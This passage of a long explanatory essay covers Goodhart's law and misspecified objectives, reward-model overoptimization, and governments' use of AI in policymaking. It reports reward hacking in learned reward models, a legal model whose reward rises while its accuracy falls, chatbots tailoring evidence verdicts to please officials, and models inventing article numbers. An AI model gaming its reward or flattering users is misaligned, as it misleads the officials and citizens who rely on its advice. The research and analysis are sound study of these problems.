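| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14.6 | 1.0 |

A ministry that compares 1,000 projects has a 63 percent chance of including at least one blunder, and if it does, it will pick a blunder. It would do better to compare only 100. Because these blunders are all the same size, a search of 10,000 projects would find about ten of them and could start to choose the best of them. With truly heavy-tailed errors, however, a wider search keeps finding larger blunders. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such errors are independent of true value, and true value has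 a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected value of the chosen option eventually falls back to the average of all options. The health department's seat belt campaign, which ranked first because of a guess about publicity, looks like a blunder of this kind.

When a measure's errors are independent of the goal, choosing the option with the highest score can be useless, but it is no worse than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong kind in which the worst options have the largest errors, so the option with the highest score is the worst for the goal. Soviet reporting was somewhat similar, because the factories furthest behind their plans had to invent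 the most output to appear to have met them.

One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that treating errors as random noise misses the usual problem, which is that a measure behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dolls. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart effects makes room for this objection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain its four kinds using AI systems that answer questions:

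| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains noise, and selection favors lucky noise | An evaluator overrates an answer by chance |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary options fails for extreme ones | Longer answers are better, but only up to a point |
| Causal | The measure and the goal share a cause, so raising the measure does not raise the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds no information |
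| Adversarial | Somebody manipulates the measure | The system deliberately misleads its evaluator |

The remedies differ as well. Better estimates reduce regressional error, but they won't stop a manager from reporting potatoes that do not exist.

### Leaving something out

Even a perfectly accurate score can mislead if it covers only part of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, and value the site by the sum of the four. Attention and space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. The designers tell the software to maximize only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

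Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Software's score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the software does what its designers hoped, because revenue and engagement are easy to raise when they are low. The last step raises its score by about 0.1 and lowers the true total by almost 2. The software reduces diversity and well-being only because doing so frees resources for what its score counts. Edwin Paxson's bomber study at RAND undervalued crews in much the same way.

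The damage in this example is limited because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can reach any chosen size. The attributes must share resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The set of states that are both possible and at least tolerable must be bounded, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Any fixed, incomplete objective that rewards more of each listed attribute will then eventually cause a loss of that size, whatever method the optimizer uses.

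"Eventually" matters because the theorem describes an optimizer that gets as close as possible to the maximum of its objective, and it does not establish how soon the harm begins. No Soviet ministry or Pentagon office came close to optimizing so completely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a random or simple policy is safe, and disaster comes from a highly capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes. It also proves that limiting the AI's capability by the right amount both avoids disaster and produces something valuable, as stopping at 5 would for the website.

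Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The first is to require the software to keep diversity and well-being at their starting level, so that any increase in its score is a real gain. To set such constraints, someone has to know which goods the objective omits. The second is to keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the moment. This works if the system does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

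An objective that includes everything people care about can still fail if the weights are wrong. Neth criticized the theorem in 2026 for considering only objectives that omit something, and Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extended it to complete objectives in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In one of their examples, the objective for a restaurant's software includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but with the wrong weights the software may maximize meals and give up satisfaction entirely. They prove that such weightings exist, not that they are likely. Kantorovich's planners faced the same difficulty when they had to choose a ratio of goods.

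### Rewarding the task that can be measured

People also respond to an objective by shifting their effort toward what it measures. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why a strong reward for a measured task can be worse than a weak one.

Suppose a factory manager puts effort x into quantity, which planners can measure, and y into quality, which they can't. Pride in the work is worth 3 per unit of effort on either task, and quantity also earns a bonus of b per unit. Effort costs the manager ½x² + ½y² + ½xy. The last term makes the tasks compete, because work on one makes the other more tiring. The manager adds effort to each task until another unit costs as much as it brings, so x + ½y = 3 + b and y + ½x = 3. Solving these gives x = 2 + 4b/3 and y = 2 − 2b/3. If the output is worth quantity times quality, the results are:

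| Bonus | Quantity | Quality | Worth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, a bonus of 1.5 achieves nothing, and a bonus of 3 makes the output worthless while raising the measured quantity from 2 to 6. Soviet steel mills were responding to a strong bonus of this kind when they met targets set in tons by rolling their sheets too thick.

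The result holds only if the manager cares somewhat about quality without being paid for it and more work on one task makes the other harder. Without the ½xy term, quality would stay at 3 whatever the bonus, so planners could safely reward quantity.

### When people respond to the rule

The economist Robert Lucas raised a different problem in 1976. Governments were predicting the effects of new policies with statistical models of how people had behaved under old ones, but a new policy could change that behavior.

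Suppose past data show that unemployment is 6 percent when inflation matches expectations, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. If people expect 2 percent inflation and the government produces 6, unemployment falls to 4 percent. A plan to keep it there with 6 percent inflation would fail even if the objective and the data were perfect, because once people expect 6 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 6 percent and the country is left with higher inflation. Similarly, insurgents in Vietnam could defeat a strategy of attrition by choosing when to fight.

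Lucas proposed modeling what people want and know, instead of only their habits. His critique matters more in practice when people notice a policy change and can adjust to it quickly.

### Whether there is a real goal

These models all assume a true goal that the stated objective only approximates. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem casts doubt on whether a whole society has such a goal. Suppose a town has three equal groups of voters. One ranks a clinic above a school above a road, another ranks the school above the road above the clinic, and the last ranks the road above the clinic above the school. Two-thirds of voters prefer the clinic to the school, two-thirds the school to the road, and two-thirds the road to the clinic. Every option loses to another, so majority voting gives the planners no best option.

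Arrow proved that this defect extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking while meeting three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, society does too; the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person always gets their way. The theorem uses only rankings, so planners can escape it by adding up how strongly people feel. But then they need a common unit, and choosing one can be contentious, as it was when the health department chose earnings.

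Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, argued in 1973 that social problems have no definitive formulation. Planners who attribute poverty to low wages will look to the labor market, while those who attribute it to poor schooling will look to education, so how they define the problem largely determines the solution. Planners also cannot build a freeway as an experiment and then easily remove it.

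The objection is strong against any claim to have found society's objective, but the other models remain relevant because the theorem about omitted goods can apply to each citizen separately. People who disagree about everything else may all lose if an optimizer ruins something they all value.

Refusing to state an objective does not avoid choosing one. Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* notes that leaving decisions to the market also implicitly chooses values. The American armed services' separate plans before 1961 likewise rested on conflicting objectives, which stayed hidden until analysts compared them. Exposing such conflicts is a good reason to state objectives, but a much weaker reason to attach large bonuses or a powerful optimizer to them.

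### Over-optimization in learned reward models

Experimenters can avoid the dispute over the real goal by defining one themselves. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that learns from comparisons of answers to predict which ones people will prefer. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated high scores from it as the real goal. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimized answers to score well on the smaller models.

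In one method, a language model wrote many answers and the one that the small reward model scored highest was chosen, much as the ministry picked a project. As selection pressure increased, the true score first rose and then fell. It followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. By this formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. Independent normal errors cannot produce such a fall, so Gao and colleagues attributed it mainly to extremal effects, in which the reward model scores answers unlike those it was trained on.

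*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train no separate reward model, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 to measure how much additional data helps. They found that the best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40 percent over this 500-fold increase. In their theory, whichever is scarcer, data or optimization, limits the gain. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model's judgments in place of people's.

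Pressure on a stated objective can begin to do damage early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while its accuracy on a test of 84 cases fell from 50 to 33 percent. Over the whole of training, its accuracy on a larger test of 320 cases fell by 43 percentage points, as it went from right to wrong on 141 cases and from wrong to right on 4. Over the same period, its answers grew longer and gained citations and legal jargon.

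In the robot training that *CriticHack* (2026) examines, the robots succeeded at their task more often, but one specific kind of failure also became more common. Someone checking only the overall success rate would have seen it rise and missed the problem.

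## What governments now ask of AI and which objectives come with it

Officials in several governments now use language models to prepare policy. Developers train these models partly on what people approve of. Most of this use is framing, in which the software summarizes evidence or drafts a paper and officials decide what to recommend. Some governments have also had AI analyze spending bids or pick out regulations to repeal, which comes closer to recommending. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, but there is little evidence that any government lets a language model decide policy alone.

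### Drafts, summaries and second opinions

British officials were early users of AI. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* describes three tools that a government team built for them. Redbox summarizes policy papers, Consult groups the responses to public consultations, and Parlex helps officials plan a bill's passage through Parliament. The government says Consult works a thousand times faster than human analysts. Speed is easy to measure, but a summary's value also depends on which points the software prioritizes. If 900 people object to a new bridge because of the noise and one engineer writes that the foundations are unsafe, a summary organized by frequency may make the engineer's warning easy to miss.

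Redbox had more than 6,000 users by the summer of 2025, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, an April 2026 study by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot for free. The Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 staff to use ChatGPT, and the Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini. The model used to prepare a minister's briefing can therefore change within months, and tests of the old model may reveal little about the new one.

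An act of Parliament also contains words written by a language model, according to an official who spoke to the journalist Will Dunn. The official said that officials decided not to publicize this. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) relies mostly on unnamed sources. Parliament could still have rejected the words, but members who didn't know where they came from had no particular reason to scrutinize them more closely.

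Some British officials test ideas on software before they take them to a minister. Steerpike, in *Civil servants turn to AI ministers to test policy plans*, reports that staff at the Home Office, the Department for Education and the Cabinet Office signed up for a service that offers AI "clones" of senior politicians. This could save a minister from reading hopeless proposals, but it could also mean that the minister never sees an option because a simulation's response to it was negative.

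In Ireland, a paper for a cabinet committee in November 2026 presented AI as a reason to rethink how government works. The technology should improve services and waiting times, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026). The government had already adopted a more measurable goal. *Apply* (2026), a plan from the Department of the Taoiseach (the prime minister's department), promises to digitalize all key public services by 2030, with 90 percent "consumed online". A department could move toward 90 percent by closing its telephone line, which would lengthen the wait for anyone who cannot use the website. The plan calls inclusion a guiding principle but sets no numerical target for it, so officials can easily neglect it while pursuing the 90 percent target.

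Irish guidelines from May 2025 let public servants use AI to draft documents, summarize reports and translate text, under human oversight (Law Society of Ireland's *State use of AI to retain human oversight* (2025)). The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence already in use in many parts of public service* (2025) adds that staff may also use AI to predict outcomes from past data and inform decisions. A prediction can frame a decision as much as a draft does, because someone has to choose which outcome to predict.

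In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used ChatGPT and similar tools for a second opinion. He was the most senior politician to describe his own use of AI. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes two of his typical questions: what other countries have done, and "should we think the complete opposite?" Critics answered that nobody had voted for ChatGPT, while his spokesperson said that no sensitive information went into it (UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*). Asking for the opposite view is a sensible precaution against flattery, but a chatbot can argue fluently for almost any position, so Kristersson still had to judge whether the opposite case was sound.

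### Spending bids, tariffs and the target of halving regulation

Britain's Spending Review of June 2025 set departments' budgets for several years, and Dunn reports that the government used AI to analyze the departments' bids. Ministers still fought over the results, and the chancellor presented them to Parliament. Dunn does not say which criteria the software applied, but changing the criteria can reorder a ranking, as it did in the disease-control studies of the 1960s.

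American officials attached a much blunter objective to AI. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on a tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office President Trump had set up. An internal presentation proposed running about 200,000 federal regulations through the tool, finding those that no statute required, and eliminating half of the total by January 20, 2026. The housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there told the paper that the tool had made errors reading the law. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

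The deadline passed without a cut close to that size. Software can list a rule for repeal in seconds, but an agency usually has to publish the proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court will uphold. These steps gave several people a chance to reject the tool's output. The target was also crude. Because it was a count of regulations, repealing an obsolete form counted as much as repealing a safety standard, much as a ton of thick steel counted as much as a ton of thin steel toward a Soviet target set in tons.

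The Department of Transportation planned to use AI to write rules as well as remove them. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department wanted to draft regulations with Gemini, and that its general counsel had told staff, "We want good enough." This standard makes speed the objective and adequate quality a constraint. It may suit a routine notice, but a small error in a rule on aircraft maintenance can cause serious harm.

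A more famous American case is the unproven suspicion that chatbots influenced the tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025. For many countries, the tariff equaled the US trade deficit in goods with that country, divided by US imports from it, then halved. If the United States bought $100 million of goods from a country and sold it $40 million, the deficit was $60 million and the tariff 30 percent. People then found that several chatbots offered much the same formula when asked how to even out trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch rightly calls the chatbots' influence "admittedly unprovable", since the formula is simple enough for an official to invent and people questioned the chatbots only after they knew the answer they were looking for. Whoever wrote the formula, its objective is clear from the arithmetic, which treats any bilateral deficit as a problem. It therefore assigned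 high tariffs to some very poor countries that can afford few American goods.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented a computer-generated character called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun that year as an assistant that helped people find services and obtain documents on the government's online portal. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, so a human politician answers for what it does. AlgorithmWatch reports that an Albanian actress has since sued over the use of her likeness.

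Rama planned to transfer decisions about tenders to the system step by step, which would be delegation if it happened. The government gave no details of human oversight at the launch. Freedom from corruption is hard to turn into an objective function because nobody can observe most bribes. A program has to score something else, such as price or completeness of paperwork, and an official can still favor a friend by writing the tender's requirements to fit the friend's company.

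The table compares the objectives in these cases and who controls them.

| Use | Objective and who set it | Who can see it | Who can reject the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| British drafts and summaries | Whatever the official's prompt asks for | Mainly the official | Senior officials, ministers, Parliament |
| British spending bids | Criteria set inside government | Officials who ran the analysis | Ministers |
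| Irish public services | Better services and waiting times, in a paper for ministers | Ministers, and the public through the press | Staff, under the 2025 guidelines |
| Swedish second opinions | Kristersson's own questions | The public knows only his examples | Kristersson |
| US deregulation tool | Half of all federal rules, in an internal presentation | The public, through the press | Agency staff and heads, courts |
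| Diella | Tenders free of corruption, promised by Rama | The promise is public, but the launch did not explain how to score bids | Rama is responsible for the system |

### Three objectives in one piece of advice

Three objectives shape the advice an official gets from AI. The first is the one in the official's prompt. The second comes from the developer, which had already trained the model to produce answers that scored well. The third comes from the official's ministry, which has targets by which Parliament, the finance ministry or voters judge it.

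Suppose a health ministry has a public target to reduce the number of patients who have waited more than a year for surgery, currently 1,000. Extra operating sessions would treat 150 of them. Telephoning everyone on the list would remove 250 names, because some patients have moved away, paid for private treatment or do not answer. An official asks a chatbot for the quickest way to cut the number waiting more than a year. The chatbot recommends the telephone calls in a clear, confident memo, the kind people tend to rate highly. The advice satisfies all three objectives without providing any operations.

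If the official instead asks how to treat the most patients, the operating sessions are the better choice, although the calls would still do more to meet the ministry's target. If the official adds that the minister likes the calls, the model may shift back toward recommending them because its training rewarded agreeable answers. Someone who reads only the final memo cannot tell which of the three objectives produced the recommendation.

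Niu (2026) explains in *The Chancellor Trap* how training can have this effect. When people rate a model's answers, the model learns to produce "the appearance of quality as judged by the labeler", because raters often cannot check whether an answer is true. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, a tendency called sycophancy. Developers also train models to be accurate and to resist false premises, so the strength of this tendency varies between models and tasks.

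Governments and owners can add their own political objectives to those the developer sets. Dunn notes that Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", that Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and that Elon Musk's company xAI once instructed its model Grok to avoid "woke" answers. A ministry that buys a foreign model may get such instructions with it.

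Outsiders cannot easily examine the developer's objective because companies disclose little about their training data. The official's prompts can be nearly as hard to see. *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain seven prompts by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. They were fairly simple questions, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

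AlgorithmWatch tried the same approach in Germany. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had told a newspaper that he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. His ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used them at all in his role as minister. Both statements may be true if official use is defined narrowly, but that definition would exclude the conversations a minister uses to develop ideas.

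### Sycophancy and slant in policy tasks

AlgorithmWatch also tested how chatbots respond to prompts of the kind officials might write. In one test, a chatbot answered two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a center-left German politician and one from the office of a center-right politician. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot wrote to the center-left office that the evidence favored strong regulation, and to the center-right office that it favored caution about sweeping regulation. It expressed medium confidence in both replies.

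The politician's name may not have caused the reversal. The first sender also expressed support for strong regulation, and the second expressed concern about the burden on companies. The prompt told the chatbot to be "maximally helpful to this recipient", which invites some tailoring. Still, real officials often mention what their minister thinks, and both emails asked for an evidence-based answer. In other cases AlgorithmWatch found, such changes made no difference, or the chatbot pointed out that it was being asked to support a presumption. The tests therefore show that the chatbot's verdict on the evidence can reverse, but they don't show how often this happens.

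A second test changed only the stated source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economics institute at a Swiss university, but at 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model judged it implausible that the foundation would make such an argument. That was reasonable grounds for doubting the attribution, but it shouldn't have lowered the argument's rating. Many people would conclude the opposite, that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent.

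Political slant is a separate problem, because a slanted model favors one side no matter who is asking. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) reviews several attempts to measure it. In one 2024 study, most of 24 models gave left-of-center answers to 11 political orientation tests. Another found that 76 percent of 43 models leaned toward the Democrats in the 2024 US presidential race. A 2025 benchmark of 2,500 political statements placed every leading model it tested left of center. The results also vary with the language of the question. However, these studies measure quiz answers, and a model that agrees with a left-wing slogan may still summarize a tax proposal fairly.

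Lucau and Voicu wanted a more realistic task, so they asked six models to write the most likely official justification for each of 15 proposals from the Romanian parliament. The proposals covered labor law, criminal law and administration. Each model answered five times per proposal, for 450 answers in all. Another language model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the justification that the proposal's sponsors had published.

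| Model | Overall closeness | Coverage of arguments | Agreement on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The models did best on proposals that followed a familiar template, such as those carrying out a European Union directive, which averaged 4.53. They did worst on politically unusual ones, such as a proposal to earmark money for a particular religious institution, which scored 3.93. For these, they gave plausible reasons based on general patterns instead of the sponsors' actual reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the widest gap between arguments and facts. It often made the right kind of argument but supported it with a wrong date or an invented article number. A busy legislator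 could easily miss such an error because the rest of the memo looks competent.

The scores are less precise than they look. The judging model never gave a score below 3, so a difference of 0.6 is nearly a third of the range it used. It also gave higher scores to longer answers, and the top three models wrote roughly twice as much as the others. All six models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may make fewer factual errors.

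Lucau and Voicu conclude that the main risk to legislators is ignorance of local context rather than a stable ideological lean. Their evidence supports the claim about local context much better than the claim about ideology. They asked the models to reproduce the sponsors' reasons, so a model with strong political views could still score very well. The study did not ask any model which proposal it would favor, or test whether its answer changed with the user's party. An official justification is also advocacy, so matching it perfectly does not show that the law is a good idea.

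### The probation contracts

Laura Gilbert, a technologist who led a data science team in Downing Street, thinks critics of AI should look harder at how governments make policy without it. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls seeing "four blokes from the same school" settle a policy overnight, over pizza and beer, to be announced the next morning. Gilbert argues that policies usually fail because nobody asked people, especially those who had to carry them out, the questions that would have exposed the flaws.

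Gilbert's main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a reform of probation in England and Wales. From 2015, private suppliers ran 21 companies that supervised low- and medium-risk offenders, and part of their pay depended on reducing reoffending. Gilbert writes that the share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but a 22 percent rise in offenses per reoffender far outweighed this.

The National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019), a review by Britain's public spending watchdog, confirms the 22 percent figure. Between 2011 and March 2017, the share of offenders who reoffended fell from 30.6 to 28.1 percent, while the average number of new offenses per reoffender rose from 3.3 to 4.0. New offenses per 100 offenders therefore rose from about 101 to about 112, so Gilbert is right that the second change outweighed the first. Total new offenses still fell by about 33,800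 because there were fewer offenders.

These figures are weak evidence about the contracts because they cover all offenders, including people whom no probation service supervised. The average had reached about 3.7 by the time the companies took over in February 2015, so more than half the rise came before then. The National Audit Office links the rise to a longer trend in which prolific offenders made up a growing share of those convicted or cautioned.

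The ministry tracked both the share of people who reoffended and the number of offenses per reoffender for each company, so it did not overlook repeat offenses. In 2016–17, 19 of the 21 companies had significantly more offenses per reoffender than in 2011, and only six had significantly reduced the share of reoffenders in every group measured. Other faults in the payment scheme were that results took two years to arrive and depended on housing, jobs and drug treatment that the companies did not control. The companies' service for people leaving prison is a better example of a target displacing its purpose. Inspectors found that staff concentrated on contractual targets instead of prisoners' needs, and that removing the service would have had a "negligible" effect on resettlement.

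Gilbert also writes that ending the contracts early cost taxpayers £467 million. The National Audit Office divides this into £171 million for termination and £296 million in extra payments, most of them meant to keep the companies operating. Even with these costs, the government expected to spend £2.3 billion on the contracts instead of the £3.7 billion it had planned.

An AI adviser could have helped with some of this. The ministry had modeled only a 2 percent fall in the companies' workload, but two years into the contracts, workloads were 16 to 48 percent below expectations. It had also assumed that 20 percent of the companies' costs were fixed, while the companies later reported 77 percent. If workload falls by 30 percent, a company with costs of 100 would see them fall to 76 under the ministry's assumption, but only to about 93 under the companies' figure. The adviser could have run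 this calculation for many cases in seconds, and a skeptical official might have asked why nobody had checked the fixed costs.

Other failures had little to do with missing analysis. Probation staff objected to the reform, and the ministry ended or abandoned its pilots because ministers wanted to move quickly. A minister who overrules experienced staff can also ignore a chatbot, or use it to argue against them. Changing the contracts did not solve everything either. Probation returned to full public ownership in 2021, yet *NAO flags concerns over Probation Service reform programme* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the service's performance in 2024–25 was 24 percentage points lower than in 2021–22.

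### Better questions or hidden influence

The case for AI in ministries is strongest where ministers would otherwise get all their advice from officials. A former senior civil servant told Dunn that ministers in the 1990s were "prisoners of their officials", because every paper and telephone call passed through the civil service. A minister who can ask a chatbot about electricity grids before a meeting is better prepared to challenge the officials who run it. The Institute for Government makes this argument too, but warns that the same minister may become attached to superficial talking points. It also notes that models have little information about what people have not written down, such as which hospital targets staff are gaming.

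Critics worry more about influence that no one notices than about obvious errors. Evidence on a policy rarely points one way, so an official who drafts advice has to decide how much weight to give cost, fairness or speed. When a model writes the first draft, the way the paragraphs are arranged may determine that weighting. The Institute for Government warns that an official who does not check for such judgments may send a minister advice that conflicts with the minister's values. AlgorithmWatch adds that if many officials ask the same model similar questions, the matching answers can look like independent agreement.

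Niu compares the model to the officials who handled documents for Chinese emperors. Late in the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who had started as messengers gained the power to decide which reports reached the emperor first. The emperor still made the final decision, but the eunuchs influenced which problems seemed urgent. The comparison fits a system that searches thousands of documents and shows a minister five. It fits less well on motive, because the eunuchs sought power for themselves, while a search program can have a similar effect without having a motive.

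Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu suspects that efficient bureaucracies hide their failures, but they may instead have fewer serious ones. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Niu presents the comparison only as a test of plausibility.

The linguist Emily Bender raised a more basic objection with Dunn, that "writing is thinking." An official who drafts a paper on probation has to work out how the companies will get paid, and may discover along the way that the data arrive two years late. Someone editing a finished draft can miss such problems. The Institute for Government, which favors using AI, sees a related problem for training. Junior officials learn a subject by gathering evidence and writing it up, the tasks models now do fastest. They will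 later need that knowledge to catch a model's mistakes.

Promises about savings could make this worse. Kyle called AI a "£45bn jackpot" for the public sector. A ministry that has to deliver its share of those savings can count the hours saved on drafting much more easily than it can count the bad policies a slower official would have stopped.

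## Experiments in which AI chooses policy for a stated goal

Ministries rarely disclose the exact objective behind the AI advice they get. Researchers who let software set taxes or pensions in a simulated economy have to write the objective down, which makes it easier to see what the software gave up to reach it. Two early projects used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to favor those that score higher. In more recent projects, a language model proposes the policy.

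### Taxing simulated builders

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), a project led by the software company Salesforce, simulated a small world in which workers gather wood and stone, trade them and earn coins by building houses. Some workers earn more per house than others. A planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. Each worker learns to maximize the benefit of its income minus the burden of its work, while the planner learns to maximize equality multiplied by productivity.

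If equality runs from 0 to 1 and is multiplied by output, an economy with equality of 0.5 and output of 1,000 scores 500, as does one with equality of 0.4 and output of 1,250. Under this formula, 25 percent more output makes up for a 20 percent loss of equality. The designers made that moral judgment before they trained the planner.

The planner scored 16 percent higher than a tax schedule based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, a standard benchmark. In the 2021 revision of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues), the gain was about 12 percent with four workers and 8.6 percent with ten.

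High earners in the simulation also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. This worked because the planner, in the revised version, put its highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates on either side. Suppose the rate is 10 percent on the first 40 coins, 60 percent on the next 120 and 10 percent on anything above that. A worker who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 140 in tax, while one who earns 20 coins one year and 280 the next pays only 90 on the same total. Zheng and colleagues saw no such avoidance under a simplified US federal schedule, where rates rise with income and concentrating income in one year saves no tax. The planner's schedule still scored best.

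The simulation also showed an indirect effect that the Saez formula misses. When the planner raised the tax rate that only the best builder paid, that builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorest workers lost income. The formula requires an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. An ordinary regression on the simulated data gave an estimate of about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3, largely because the regression ignored trade between workers.

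The 2020 team then paid people online to play the game. With these players, the AI schedule did about as well as the Saez schedule on equality and productivity, so most of its advantage in simulation disappeared, but it did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. The researchers wrote that their results were not ready for use as real policy.

### A rule that wins votes

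In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind tried to avoid choosing an economic objective themselves by training a program to win votes. In their game, one player gets 10 coins a round and the other three all get the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 percent before a rule divides it among the four.

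The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how thousands of people had played and voted. They then trained a redistribution rule to win as many of these simulated votes as possible, and tested it on new players who earned real money.

| Rival rule | Share of players who preferred the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Payment according to coins contributed | 60.8% |
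| Payment according to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| People trained and paid to win votes | 63.3% |

The winning rule mostly rewarded players for the share of their coins they gave, so a player who gave 2 coins out of 2 counted as more generous than one who gave 5 out of 10. It returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of what they had.

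The comparison with self-interested simulated players is the most useful for judging simulators. Both programs were trained in the same way to win votes, and differed only in the simulated people they were trained on. When starting incomes were unequal, the program trained on self-interested players paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. This failed with real people because the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, including the poorer three. When starting incomes were equal, the two programs' rules did equally well.

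Votes are an appealing objective, but a policy can win a majority while harming a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested adding protections for minorities to the objective. They also denied that their results supported government by AI. When incomes were most unequal, the rule their AI designed won 47.4 percent of the vote against a rule that paid people according to the fraction of their income they contributed, so it had no reliable advantage there.

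In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues again trained a program on simulated players, this time in a game about sustaining a shared resource. Its rule left real players with more than the standard rules did, partly by temporarily giving less to people who kept everything for themselves. The researchers then studied what the program did and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain. The simpler rule performed about as well, and players liked it better.

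### One hundred simulated taxpayers

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced both the planner and the workers with language models. Each of the 100 workers had a short biography, such as a teacher who favors public services or an entrepreneur who resents high taxes, and earning power drawn from US census data. Each worker chose how many hours to work. Another copy of the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, set the tax rates and revised them based on the results.

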